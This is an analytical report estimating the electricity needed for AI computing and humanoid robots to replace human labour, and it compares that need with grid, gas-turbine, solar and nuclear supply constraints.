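Estimates that ignore these methods can be far too high. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues argue in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that published estimates often leave out how efficiently large systems run and how quickly they are improving. Another version of their study, *Energy Use of AI Inference*, estimates that if a typical query used 15 times as many tokens, as reasoning models often do, energy per query would rise 13-fold, to 4.32 Wh. Improvements to the model, serving software and hardware could each cut energy use by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5, and together by a factor of 8 to 20. A service that answers a billion queries a day would use 0.8 million kWh a day. If a tenth of the queries became long ones, that would rise to 1.8 million kWh, and the efficiency measures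 would reduce it to 0.9 million.

In that example, efficiency gains almost exactly cancel the growth in long queries, but that growth is mild because nine in ten queries stay short and the total number doesn't change. Agents and video can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The IEA's figure of 50 Wh for an agent's task is a thousand times the 0.05 Wh for a text answer from the same model, an increase large enough to offset three years of efficiency improving tenfold a year.

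So far, AI use has grown faster than efficiency has improved. Electricity use by AI data centres rose 50% in 2025, while the energy needed for each task fell at least tenfold. If both figures hold for the same mix of work, AI systems did about 15 times as much work in 2025 as in 2024, measured in tasks of constant difficulty. The main providers reported three times as many active users over about the same period, which implies roughly five times as much work per user. These estimates are rough because some of the electricity was used for training, but no plausible correction would make the growth small.

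When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use offsets some or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use more than offsets the saving, as it has here. The effect has a limit for chatbots, because somebody has to read the answers. In slides from June 2026, the IEA calculated that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Agents don't have this limit, because they can work overnight with nobody waiting, and much of what they write is read only by other software.

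The energy needed to replace human work depends on the electricity used per labour-hour and the number of labour-hours that machines do. Rebound mostly affects the number of hours. If the amount of work stays fixed at what people do now, more efficient computing quickly lowers the total. If chips kept becoming 30 to 40% more energy-efficient each year for ten years and nothing else changed, the 17,500 TWh from the token method would fall to between 600 and 1,300 TWh, which is in the range the IEA already expects data centres to use in the 2030s.

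The main objection to that calculation is that it assumes nothing else changes. AI has started with the tasks that suit it. As employers move on to jobs that need judgement, long memory or weeks of sustained effort, they may need larger models that think for longer, and tokens per workday could rise to 100 million or more. The IEA also notes that competition and users' expectations push companies to offer more powerful models than tasks require. But an increase from 12 million to 100 million tokens is about eightfold, which chip improvements alone would offset in six to eight years, or better algorithms alone in just over two. Computing would permanently limit the replacement of human work only if tokens per workday kept growing indefinitely at about the rate efficiency improves, and there is little reason to expect that for a fixed set of jobs.

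At the token method's 2.5 kWh per labour-hour, AI would need about 8,750 TWh to do half the world's work. That is more than eight years of the IEA's forecast growth in total electricity consumption. If AI became able to do that much work within two or three years, efficiency might not improve fast enough to close the gap.

### Robot bodies and computing together

Adding the electricity for robot bodies gives a total for replacing all 7 trillion hours that people now work each year.

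| | Per labour-hour | All human work | Share of 2025 world consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, low (from the brain) | 0.4 kWh | 2,800 TWh | 10% |
| Computing, high (from token prices) | 2.5 kWh | 17,500 TWh | 61% |
| Robot bodies, low | 0.2 kWh | 1,400 TWh | 5% |
| Robot bodies, high | 1 kWh | 7,000 TWh | 24% |
| **Total, low** | 0.6 kWh | 4,200 TWh | 15% |
| **Total, high** | 3.5 kWh | 24,500 TWh | 86% |

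Replacing all present human work would take roughly 4,000 to 25,000 TWh of electricity a year, compared with world consumption of 28,600 TWh. At the pace of growth forecast for 2026 and 2027, the world would need four years to add the lower amount and 23 years to add the higher one, even if all the added electricity went to replacing human work.

This is an upper-end sum that holds efficiency at today's level and counts both a robot body and a share of a data centre for every labour-hour. If only half of all work needed a robot body, the total would be 3,500 to 21,000 TWh. The sum also counts some computing twice, because the figures for robot bodies already include the onboard computer. The high figure for computing still reflects the mismatch in electricity prices. Without that mismatch, the top of the range would be about 16,000 TWh.

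Electricity use could still exceed this sum. Either the top of Carlsmith's range or a workday of 70 million tokens would push the electricity needed for computing alone far above the world's present supply. The sum also leaves out training and assumes that AI does only as much work as people do today, but employers would have no reason to stop there if AI work were cheap. At the token method's rate, computing for five times the work of today's human workforce would use about 88,000 TWh a year, or three times the electricity the world now uses.

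## Energy to build the machines and to supply a larger economy

Running enough machines to do all of today's human work would take roughly 4,000 to 25,000 TWh of electricity a year. Building the machines would also take energy. If they make the economy larger, the extra goods, buildings and travel would probably take far more energy than building the machines.

### Making a robot and a server

An object's embodied energy is the energy used to make it, from mining to assembly. A rough estimate multiplies the weight of each material by the energy needed to produce a kilogram of it, then adds the results. The table does this for a hypothetical 60 kg humanoid robot, using round values typical of engineering estimates.

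| Material | Weight | Energy per kg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 22 kg | 55 kWh | 1,210 kWh |
| Steel | 15 kg | 8 kWh | 120 kWh |
| Battery | 8 kg | 55 kWh | 440 kWh |
| Plastics and rubber | 7 kg | 28 kWh | 200 kWh |
| Copper | 4 kg | 17 kWh | 70 kWh |
| Magnets | 2 kg | 80 kWh | 160 kWh |
| Circuit boards and chips | 2 kg | 800 kWh | 1,600 kWh |
| **Whole robot** | 60 kg | | 3,800 kWh |

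Machining, scrap, assembly and shipping might add another 50%, for a total of 5,700 kWh. The figure for electronics is the least certain, because their energy per kilogram could be wrong by a factor of two. They make up 3% of the weight and 42% of the energy. Recycled aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy of new metal, so using it throughout would cut the materials total by 30%.

A robot that draws 350 watts and works 2,000 hours a year uses 700 kWh of electricity annually. If it lasts five years, its embodied energy comes to 1,140 kWh a year, more than it takes to run. A robot that works three shifts, or 6,000 hours a year, uses 2,100 kWh, so building it accounts for a smaller share of the total, unless the longer hours wear it out sooner. Where the electricity comes from fossil fuels, this comparison understates the energy needed to run the robot. The embodied figure includes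 fuel burned in power stations, while the running figure counts only the electricity delivered, and a coal or gas plant burns roughly two kilowatt-hours of fuel for each kilowatt-hour of electricity.

A billion of these robots, replaced every five years, would take 1,140 TWh a year to build, or 0.6% of all the energy the world uses. This estimate counts materials, so it leaves out energy used elsewhere, such as in the robot factory and the offices of the engineers who designed the robot. A cruder method multiplies the robot's price by the world's average energy use per dollar of GDP, about 1.6 kWh. The IEA reports that some makers hope to sell humanoids for $20,000 to $30,000. By this method, a $20,000 robot would take 32,000 kWh to build, over five times the materials estimate. Even then, building the billion robots would take only 3.5% of the world's energy.

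The price method works badly for AI servers because much of what buyers pay for leading chips is profit. Life-cycle data are thin, since manufacturers tend to report carbon emissions rather than energy. But a server uses so much electricity when running that a precise estimate of the energy needed to make it hardly matters. Suppose a server with eight AI chips took 10,000 kWh to make. Running at 12 kW, it would use that much in 35 days. Even if it took ten times as much energy to make, that would be less than a quarter of the 420,000 kWh it could use in four years.

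### How growth turns into energy demand

To estimate the energy needs of a larger economy, economists use an elasticity: the percentage by which energy use rises when output rises by 1%, with technology and policy unchanged. For small changes,

energy growth ≈ output growth × elasticity.

With an elasticity of 0.7, an economy that produces 10% more needs about 7% more energy.

Past growth gives only a rough idea of how much energy demand rises with GDP. According to the IEA, world energy demand has grown by 1.9% a year since 2000 and GDP by 3.3%, a ratio of just under 0.6. This ratio isn't a true elasticity, because efficiency was improving over the same period. In rich countries, for example, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s while GDP per person has risen by a quarter. Growth probably still raised demand there, but better technology and a shift towards services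 reduced it by more.

### Why bp and the IEA disagree

Productivity gains from AI might raise world energy demand by 15% by 2035, according to the oil company bp's *Energy Outlook 2025*, as reported in *AI data centres to swallow 10% of global power surge* (Young, 2025). That effect is 20 times as large as that of data centres. The IEA puts the effect of AI-led growth in the same year at 1 to 4%.

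The two parts of bp's result are consistent. A twentieth of 15% is 0.75% of the world's energy, or about 1,400 TWh, which lies between the IEA's central and highest projections for data centres in 2035. The 15% that AI adds is easy to confuse with another figure from the same outlook. Bailey (2025), in *Uncertain energy future*, reports that energy consumption grows by about 15% from all causes in the first half of bp's Current Trajectory scenario, which follows existing policies and trends to 2050.

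The IEA built its estimate on work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD started from experiments on how much AI speeds up particular tasks, estimated the effect on each industry in each country, and traced the effects through trade. It found that AI could make world GDP 1.3 to 3.8% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The IEA put this extra output into its energy models and found that energy demand would rise by 0.9 to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules. That implies an elasticity of about 0.7. The headline range of 1 to 4% is probably the same increase as a share of the energy that reaches final users, which is a smaller total of around 450 exajoules.

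Young's report doesn't give the growth that bp assumed, but the IEA's elasticity implies that GDP would have to be about 22% higher for energy demand to be 15% higher. AI would have to add about two percentage points to growth every year for a decade. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much AI will raise output, since even with an elasticity of 1, the 15% would require four times the OECD's highest GDP gain.

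Other forecasts fall on both sides of the gap. The IEA cites estimates from the economist Daron Acemoglu, the bank Goldman Sachs, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and the McKinsey Global Institute, whose figure includes other kinds of automation. The table's figures are calculated with an elasticity of 0.7 for every estimate, on the assumption that GDP rises in line with productivity.

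| Forecast | Extra GDP after ten years | Extra energy demand |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 0.6–1.1% |
| OECD, used by the IEA | 1.3–3.8% | 0.9–2.6% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 5% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 8–14% | 6–9% |
| McKinsey | 5–40% | 4–26% |
| bp | 22% (implied) | 15% |

An extra two percentage points a year would take world growth above 5%, about the pace of the 1960s. That is possible, but AI would need to spread quickly well beyond office work. The OECD's central case assumes that firms adopt AI at a medium pace and that AI keeps improving at its recent rate, so the IEA's range is better treated as a cautious estimate than as an upper limit.

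The IEA expects most of the economic gain from AI to be in rich countries and in services such as finance and software, which use little energy per dollar. It projects that energy demand in rich countries will keep falling without this boost, and will stay level if the boost is at the top of its range. But the decline may not continue. IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that US energy demand rose by more than 2% that year, one of the fastest increases since 2000. A harsh winter, strong economic growth and data centres all contributed.

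The IEA also concludes that energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-led growth will. Figures from bp's chief economist, Spencer Dale, in JPT's *BP Sees Steady Demand for Oil, Gas in Short Term* (2025) support this. The energy needed for a given amount of output fell by about 2% a year in the 2010s, but by only 1.5% a year over the past five years. Dale said nobody fully understands the slowdown. If the slower rate lasted a decade, the world would use 5% more energy than at the old rate, about twice the top of the IEA's 0.9 to 2.6% range for AI.

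### Energy that AI could save

AI can also reduce energy use. The IEA estimates that existing applications could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that reaches final users, if industry, transport and buildings all adopted them. Industry could save about 8 of those exajoules. A Brazilian tool, for example, predicts the heat inside a blast furnace so that operators can use less fuel and material for each tonne of iron. Such models are usually small and specialised, and need far less computing than the large models behind chatbots and agents.

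The potential saving is about three times the energy the IEA expects data centres to use in 2035, but it is not a forecast. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Many machines also produce no usable data. Only 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10 to 15% of its gas meters are smart meters. Regulation can discourage savings too. Many utilities earn an approved return on what they invest in equipment, so a new power line can be more profitable for them than software that makes it unnecessary.

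The IEA warns against subtracting the 13.5 exajoules of savings from the 6 to 19 exajoules that growth might add. It took the savings from case studies and the added demand from economic models, and it leaves both out of its main scenarios. Cheaper heating or transport would also lead people to use more of it, which would offset some of the savings. The added demand looks more likely than the savings to appear in full, because firms will use AI to raise output whether or not utilities learn to use it well.

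### What people without jobs would still use

As Read argued, the energy machines use mostly adds to the energy used by the people they replace, but less commuting and office use can save more energy than his argument suggests.

An office worker who drives 30 km a day to work and back, 230 days a year, uses about 4,500 kWh of petrol a year. Twelve square metres of office, at 200 kWh per square metre, adds 2,400 kWh. Eliminating both uses would save 6,900 kWh, close to the maximum of 7,000 kWh of electricity that machines would need to replace a full-time worker, at 3.5 kWh per labour-hour. If the car were electric, the commute would use only 1,400 kWh and the saving would fall to 3,800 kWh.

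Few of the world's workers fit this description. Many work on farms, on building sites or in shops, and walk or take a bus to get there. The office saving also depends on the owner closing the building, since a half-empty one needs nearly as much heating as a full one. People without jobs would spend more time at home in winter and use more heating there. An extra 7,000 km of holiday driving would cancel the saving on the commute.

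### From partial to full automation

The bp and IEA estimates describe economies in which people still do most of the work. The OECD's method measures how much AI speeds up workers' tasks, and in the trials the IEA lists, AI typically cut the time tasks took by 15 to 50%. Under full automation, there would be no working hours left to shorten, and output would depend on how many machines existed and how quickly they could make more. The OECD's method doesn't model this.

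The IEA cites scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which GDP grows by 18% a year if AI matches people at all mental tasks. After ten years, the economy would be 5.2 times as large. With an elasticity of 0.7, energy use would be 5.2^0.7, or 3.2 times as high. This calculation raises the factor by which output grows to the power of the elasticity, because the simple formula is inaccurate for changes this large.

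However, there is little reason to expect the elasticity to stay at 0.7, because the IEA's figure reflects growth led by services. An economy that multiplied its robots would expand mines, smelters, factories and construction, which use much more energy per dollar. With an elasticity of 1, energy use would rise 5.2-fold. A post-labour economy that shared its gains worldwide could also need more energy than one that left them with rich owners, because extra income in poorer countries leads more directly to energy-intensive purchases such as cars and air conditioners.

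Replacing human work does not in itself require vastly more energy. Even the highest estimate, 25,000 TWh a year, is about 13% of the energy the world now uses, and a society could in principle take the gains as free time and produce no more than before. David Shapiro's point that ending all scarcity is physically impossible suggests a stronger claim, that a post-labour world would need vastly more energy, but this holds only if output grows several-fold. At an elasticity of 0.7 and with today's technology, the economy would have to become 2.7 times as large to double its energy use. It would reach that size in six years at 18% growth, or in about 30 years at the average rate since 2000. The slower rate would leave much more time to improve efficiency and build new supply.

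## Grid connections, gas turbines and the pace of supply this decade

World electricity use grows by about 1,000 TWh a year, more than twice what all data centres use. Yet companies with billions to spend on data centres often cannot get power for them, because they need it at a particular place and time. A surplus in one region is of little use in another unless power lines with spare capacity connect the two.

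Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot deliver it to them. When the lines from a cheap power station are full, the grid operator has to run a more expensive one closer to the customers. Such congestion and other inefficiencies added $11.5 billion to US costs in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

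Most shortages also last only a few hours. Engineers build grids for the highest demand of the year, so much of the equipment stands idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. The IEA calculates that existing power systems have room for all the data centres it expects by 2035, provided the centres can cut their demand for 0.1 to 1% of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours. Data centres could switch to batteries or postpone some computing, but chips cost so much more than electricity that owners are reluctant to leave them idle.

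Data centres also cluster, so although they use 1.7% of the world's electricity, they use 20 to 30% in some states and cities. In Alberta, Canada, developers requested 16 GW for data centres, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary limit of 1.2 GW. Kauf (2026) reports in *Powering the Digital Economy* that developers are building 21 large AI data centres in the United States, all but two of them no more than 65 km from a city of 100,000 people or more.

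### What a large new load has to wait for

A data centre takes one to two years to build. It also needs power stations, transmission lines, transformers, a grid connection, and permits for much of this work. Permits are a large part of the wait for transmission lines. IFP, a US think tank, describes ten-year delays in permitting new lines and connecting power stations. The other figures in the table are the IEA's for 2026.

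| Requirement | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| New transmission line and its permits | Around 10 years in the US (IFP) |

These waits overlap because a developer can order a transformer while the grid operator is still studying the connection. The total delay is therefore closer to the longest wait than to the sum of the waits.

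Estimates of the wait for transformers differ. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts it at four to five years, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom. In late 2025, Zhou's *AI, power and the new geopolitics of energy* put it at two to three years, matching the IEA's figure, and noted some signs of improvement. Even the shorter wait is longer than the time it takes to put up a data centre building.

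### Gas generation on site

Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power, almost always from gas. When xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. It ran the turbines less after a 150-megawatt grid connection came into service.

Many others plan to build on-site power stations, but few have started. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 GW of these projects and found that three-quarters of the capacity was still at the pre-construction stage in February 2026. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, enough to supply 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand. In the United States, where most of it will be, on-site gas would cover only 6 to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity.

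The turbines' capacity is larger than the demand they can serve because developers need spares. Data centre operators usually aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A single gas turbine is available for only 85 to 95% of the year, after repairs and maintenance. If a developer bought ten 100-megawatt turbines for a one-gigawatt data centre, and each was available 95% of the time, all ten would be working only 0.95^10, or 60%, of the time. With 13 turbines, at least ten would be working 99.7% of the time, which leaves 27 hours of shortage a year. The developer would need 16 turbines to exceed 99.999%.

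This example needs 60% more capacity than the load, within the IEA's range of 30 to 70%. It assumes that turbines fail independently, but a broken gas pipeline would stop them all at once. Turbines also respond too slowly to follow sudden changes in AI demand. In one case, demand from a block of AI servers jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, and only batteries or similar equipment can respond that fast.

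On-site gas power is expensive because it needs spare turbines. With turbines available 85% of the time, the IEA puts its cost in the United States at 18 to 22 cents per kilowatt-hour, while large industrial customers in the cheapest states pay as little as 6 cents for grid power. On-site gas may also be no quicker than waiting for a grid connection, because turbines are scarce too.

### Turbine backlogs in late 2026

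Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, to their highest level in 25 years. US buyers ordered about 54 GW, a little over 40% of the total, which implies worldwide orders of roughly 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year.

Data centres were not the main cause worldwide. The IEA found that only about 10% of US orders were to power them directly, although another 24 GW was for states where data centres already use a lot of power or are growing quickly. Utilities elsewhere also ordered turbines to meet general demand growth, and some buyers ordered early because they feared longer waits.

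The backlog of gas turbine orders has continued to grow. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that GE Vernova, the largest US manufacturer, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The company plans to make 24 GW a year by 2028, and at that rate its 116 GW backlog would take almost five years to fill. Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and waits of three years or more, according to *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). Its executives said in November that high demand could last until 2035, according to *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026). Turbine prices have risen by 50%, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026).

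High prices are attracting more supply. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market, and the three largest producers are all expanding (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). But the large firms are cautious after earlier years of weak orders, and are mostly adding output at existing factories instead of building new ones.

For a post-labour economy, the number of turbines factories make each year matters more than the wait for delivery. A five-year wait delays the first power station by five years, but supply then grows as fast as factories can deliver. If the world's factories make 55 GW of turbines a year and the turbines run at a capacity factor of 60%, each year's output adds about 290 TWh of annual generation. At that pace, gas alone would take about 14 years to reach the 4,000 TWh a year in the lowest estimate for replacing all human work,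 and more than 80 years to reach the 25,000 TWh in the highest. Gas can help power the next decade's data centres, but full automation would need other sources or many more turbine factories.

### Why the connection queues look so long

The United States has separate grid connection queues for power stations and for large customers. The queues for power stations held about 2,061 GW of generation and storage, according to a Berkeley Lab count cited in Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Developers built only 13% of the capacity that joined these queues between 2000 and 2020. The median wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months for power stations completed in 2005 to 55 months for those completed in 2023.

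Works in Progress blames long waits for grid connections on the first-come, first-served rule. Joining the queue is cheap, so developers request several sites for one project or apply before they have a customer. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies for the projects behind, which lengthens the wait and encourages further speculative requests.

Large customers' requests to connect to Texas's main grid, run by ERCOT, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The queue reached 438 GW by June, almost 90% of it for data centres, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. By August it was an estimated 474 GW, as Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. By comparison, ERCOT's record peak demand, set in July 2026, is 91 GW.

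Most of these projects cannot be real, because running all 474 GW continuously would use about 4,150 TWh a year, more than eight times what the world's data centres used in 2025. James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, blamed speculation by developers for overstated queues, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the state's grid-connection queue. Projects that fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT paused new data-centre connections and aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

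Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had data-centre requests for 293 GW but submitted only 45 GW to ERCOT's new review process, an early sorting that gives a better idea of real demand. Of the 45 GW, 10 GW was already connected. The remaining 35 GW is slightly more than Oncor's record peak of 33.3 GW, so the strain on the local grid is serious even without the speculative projects.

### The United States and China

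Visitors to China's AI centres in 2025 found that people there treated energy supply "as a given", according to Fortune (2025). China had kept building power stations and power lines. US electricity use stayed almost flat from 2005 to 2023, so American utilities and manufacturers were not used to rapid growth.

China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage. The two figures cover different technologies, and the US total includes batteries, which store electricity but generate none. Even at low capacity factors of 15 to 20%, China's additions would generate 570 to 760 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

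Wood Mackenzie expects China's data centres to triple their electricity use to about 774 TWh by 2030, or 6% of the national total, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. This is hard to reconcile with the IEA's central forecast of 945 TWh for data centres worldwide. But even if Wood Mackenzie is right, the increase of about 500 TWh is less than the annual output of the wind and solar capacity China added in 2025. This compares only yearly totals, and China's data centres still rely heavily on coal, partly because they need power at night and in calm weather.

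China's experience suggests that a country can expand energy supply quickly if it starts building before demand arrives, which is evidence against a general shortage of energy for automation.

### Who pays for the new supply

A new data centre can make other customers' electricity cheaper or more expensive. Fixed costs make up around 40 to 60% of the total cost of power stations and grids. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $5 billion a year and sells 100 TWh, so its fixed cost is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centres buy another 10 TWh and the grid has spare capacity, the fixed cost falls to about 4.5 cents. If the grid needs upgrades that cost $1 billion a year, the fixed cost rises to about 5.5 cents, unless the data centres pay for the upgrades.

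The IEA found only a weak relationship between growth in electricity demand and retail prices from 2019 to 2024, and US states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price rises. However, statewide averages can hide local increases, and the period ended before much of the recent construction.

The clearest case of rising costs is PJM, the largest US grid, which runs from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. It holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in future years. The cost of these auctions rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. PJM's independent market monitor said forecast data-centre demand was a major cause, although slow connections and changes to the auction rules also contributed. Works in Progress reports that the auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue had been running. Customers were partly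 paying for data centres that might never open, since PJM's forecasts may include duplicate and speculative requests.

Utilities or regulators in 24 US states have approved or proposed measures to shift risk onto large customers, such as deposits, minimum payments and exit fees. Virginia will apply such rules to customers with demand above 25 megawatts from January 2027, and the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres about twice what other large customers pay. Few states require data centres to cover the full cost of serving them, and legislators in Georgia abandoned a bill that would have barred utilities from passing those costs to other customers.

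Local opposition can stop data centre projects that already have funding and an electricity supply. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion. Residents object to noise, water use and pollution as well as higher bills, so cheaper turbines or faster grid connections would not satisfy all of them.

### Whether power or chips limit AI first

Many people in the industry think power is the tighter limit. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that US AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and called meeting that need a significant challenge. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, mainly because of a shortage of electrical equipment. Live Science takes the same view in the title *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*.

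Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, disagrees. A December 2025 article listed in its *AI energy use* argues that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". In a separate analysis of a national AI project, Epoch AI concluded that "for a while" power would not limit even a very large training run more than chips would. It forecasts that US AI capacity could plausibly pass 50 GW by 2030, close to 5% of the country's generating capacity. Anthropic's estimate is also 50 GW, but by 2028, so part of the disagreement is about speed.

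The costs support Epoch AI's side. An advanced AI data centre costs $40 to 50 billion per gigawatt, or $8 to 10 billion a year if it lasts five years. A one-gigawatt centre running at 70% of full load would use 6.1 TWh a year. Paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for on-site gas instead of 6 cents for grid power would add about $860 million a year, roughly a tenth of the yearly capital cost. A company that expects good returns from its chips would pay that to open a year earlier.

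A company that pays more for a turbine may just take it from another buyer. The whole industry can grow faster only if high prices bring new supply, such as fuel cells, smaller engines or more factories. This new supply is being added, but it takes time.

Chip supply is also limited. AI processors need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and its makers can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. At that rate, the data centres in the Texas queue alone would take all the world's AI memory for more than a decade. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and inventories fell from almost four months' supply to three weeks.

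For now, memory looks like the tighter limit on AI worldwide, while power limits where and when particular data centres can open. The United States expands its grid more slowly than China but has about half of the world's AI capacity by Epoch AI's estimate, so power has not so far determined which country leads. A memory factory takes about two years to start production, but buyers who order a gas turbine now may wait until 2031. If memory supply recovers first, power will become the tighter limit in places that have not expanded their grids.

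### Are power shortages slowing robots?

The ten million humanoids that Wood Mackenzie expects by 2035 would use 6 TWh a year, less than a single one-gigawatt data centre running continuously, and their demand would be spread over thousands of sites. A warehouse with 200 adult-sized robots, each drawing 350 watts from the socket for an eight-hour shift, would need 560 kWh a day. Charging them over eight hours at night would take 70 kW, less than a ten-thousandth of what a one-gigawatt data centre draws at full load.

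Robot batteries let owners choose when to buy electricity, especially if they keep spares to swap in during a shift, but owners also need a rate that makes it worthwhile. Works in Progress points out that the wholesale cost of the 4 kWh used by a clothes dryer can range from minus 12 cents to $20, but a household on a fixed rate always pays 64 cents. A warehouse on a fixed rate would save nothing by waiting until midnight to charge its robots.

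This flexibility covers only a small part of robots' demand before 2035. Almost all of that demand will come from industrial robots, most of which are fixed arms that draw power whenever the factory is working. The factories that make robots' parts can also be large loads. The biggest US battery plants draw 115 megawatts, and the first phase of the chipmaker TSMC's Arizona plant will draw 200 megawatts.

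There is little evidence for the claim by Wood Mackenzie's Liew that power constraints are "becoming a real brake" on robot adoption. The Wood Mackenzie announcement names no robot project that a power shortage has delayed. The company estimates that powering a US$16,000 Unitree G1 costs US$82 a year, so tripling electricity prices would add only US$164 a year. China, where power is comparatively easy to get, takes most new industrial robots and has nearly 90% of the humanoids now in use.

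Power shortages could still slow the rollout of robots indirectly, by delaying the data centres that train their AI. Wood Mackenzie leaves those data centres' electricity out of its robot totals to avoid counting it twice, and its announcement gives no example of such a delay.

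## Renewable and nuclear power for a large automated workforce

At the rate factories now make gas turbines, gas could supply only a small part of the electricity needed for full automation, so most of it would have to come from other sources. Solar and nuclear power both have supporters who think they could provide it. A convenient benchmark for both is RethinkX's estimate that a billion humanoid robots would use 3,650 TWh a year, which is a little below the lowest estimate for replacing all human work, about 4,000 TWh.

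### How much capacity the job needs

Generating 3,650 TWh in a year requires an average output of 417 GW. That would take about 460 GW of nuclear capacity at a capacity factor of 90%, or about 2,450 GW of solar capacity at a capacity factor of 17%.

Real fleets do worse than this. The *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives an average capacity factor of 83.7% for the world's reactors in 2025. The solar fleet grew from roughly 2,200 to 2,800 GW that year and generated 2,778 TWh, which implies a capacity factor of just under 13%. Many panels sit on badly angled roofs or in cloudy countries, and grid operators sometimes switch solar farms off when they can't use the power.

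| | Nuclear | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed at 90% and 17% | 460 GW | 2,450 GW |
| Capacity needed at 2025 averages | 500 GW | 3,300 GW |
| World fleet at the end of 2025 | 400 GW | 2,800 GW |
| New capacity in 2025 | 3 GW | Over 600 GW |
| Growth in yearly output in 2025 | 35 TWh | 636 TWh |
| Time to add 3,650 TWh at that growth | 104 years | 6 years |

To run a large automated workforce on either solar or nuclear power, the world would have to roughly double its current solar or nuclear fleet. At 2025's pace of building, that could take six years for solar and about a century for nuclear.

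The gap between nuclear power and solar and wind looks even wider when only capacity is compared. The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* reports 4.4 GW of new nuclear capacity in 2025 and 180 times as much new solar and wind capacity. (It counts four new reactors, while the IEA counts three.) Yearly output is the fairer comparison, and by that measure solar and wind together still grew by about 840 TWh, 24 times as much as nuclear.

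### Whether solar can keep doubling

Solar power generated 256 TWh in 2015, 1,333 TWh in 2022 and 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* by the energy think tank Ember. Output doubled about every three years over that decade.

The high estimate of the energy needed to replace all human work is about 25,000 TWh a year. For solar to supply this on top of what it already supplies, its annual output would have to reach 27,800 TWh, ten times the 2025 level. That is about 3.3 doublings, which would take about ten years if output doubled every three years.

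This is the strongest argument for solar, but it assumes that output will keep growing at the same percentage rate even as the quantities become very large. In the tenth year, solar output would have to rise by about 5,700 TWh, nine times the increase in 2025. Panel factories, installers and grids would have to expand to match.

Solar growth already shows signs of slowing. Annual installations rose by only 11%, from 582 GW in 2024 to 647 GW in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember*. Solar output still rose by 30% that year because even constant yearly additions are large relative to a small fleet. As the fleet grows, that percentage will fall unless annual installations speed up again.

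| Growth of solar after 2025 | Time to add 3,650 TWh | Time to add 25,000 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Output doubles every three years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Each year adds 11% more output than the year before | 4 years | 15 years |
| Each year adds the same output as 2025 | 6 years | 39 years |

Powering a billion humanoids would be manageable in all three cases. The pace of solar growth matters much more for powering the machines and computing needed to replace all human work.

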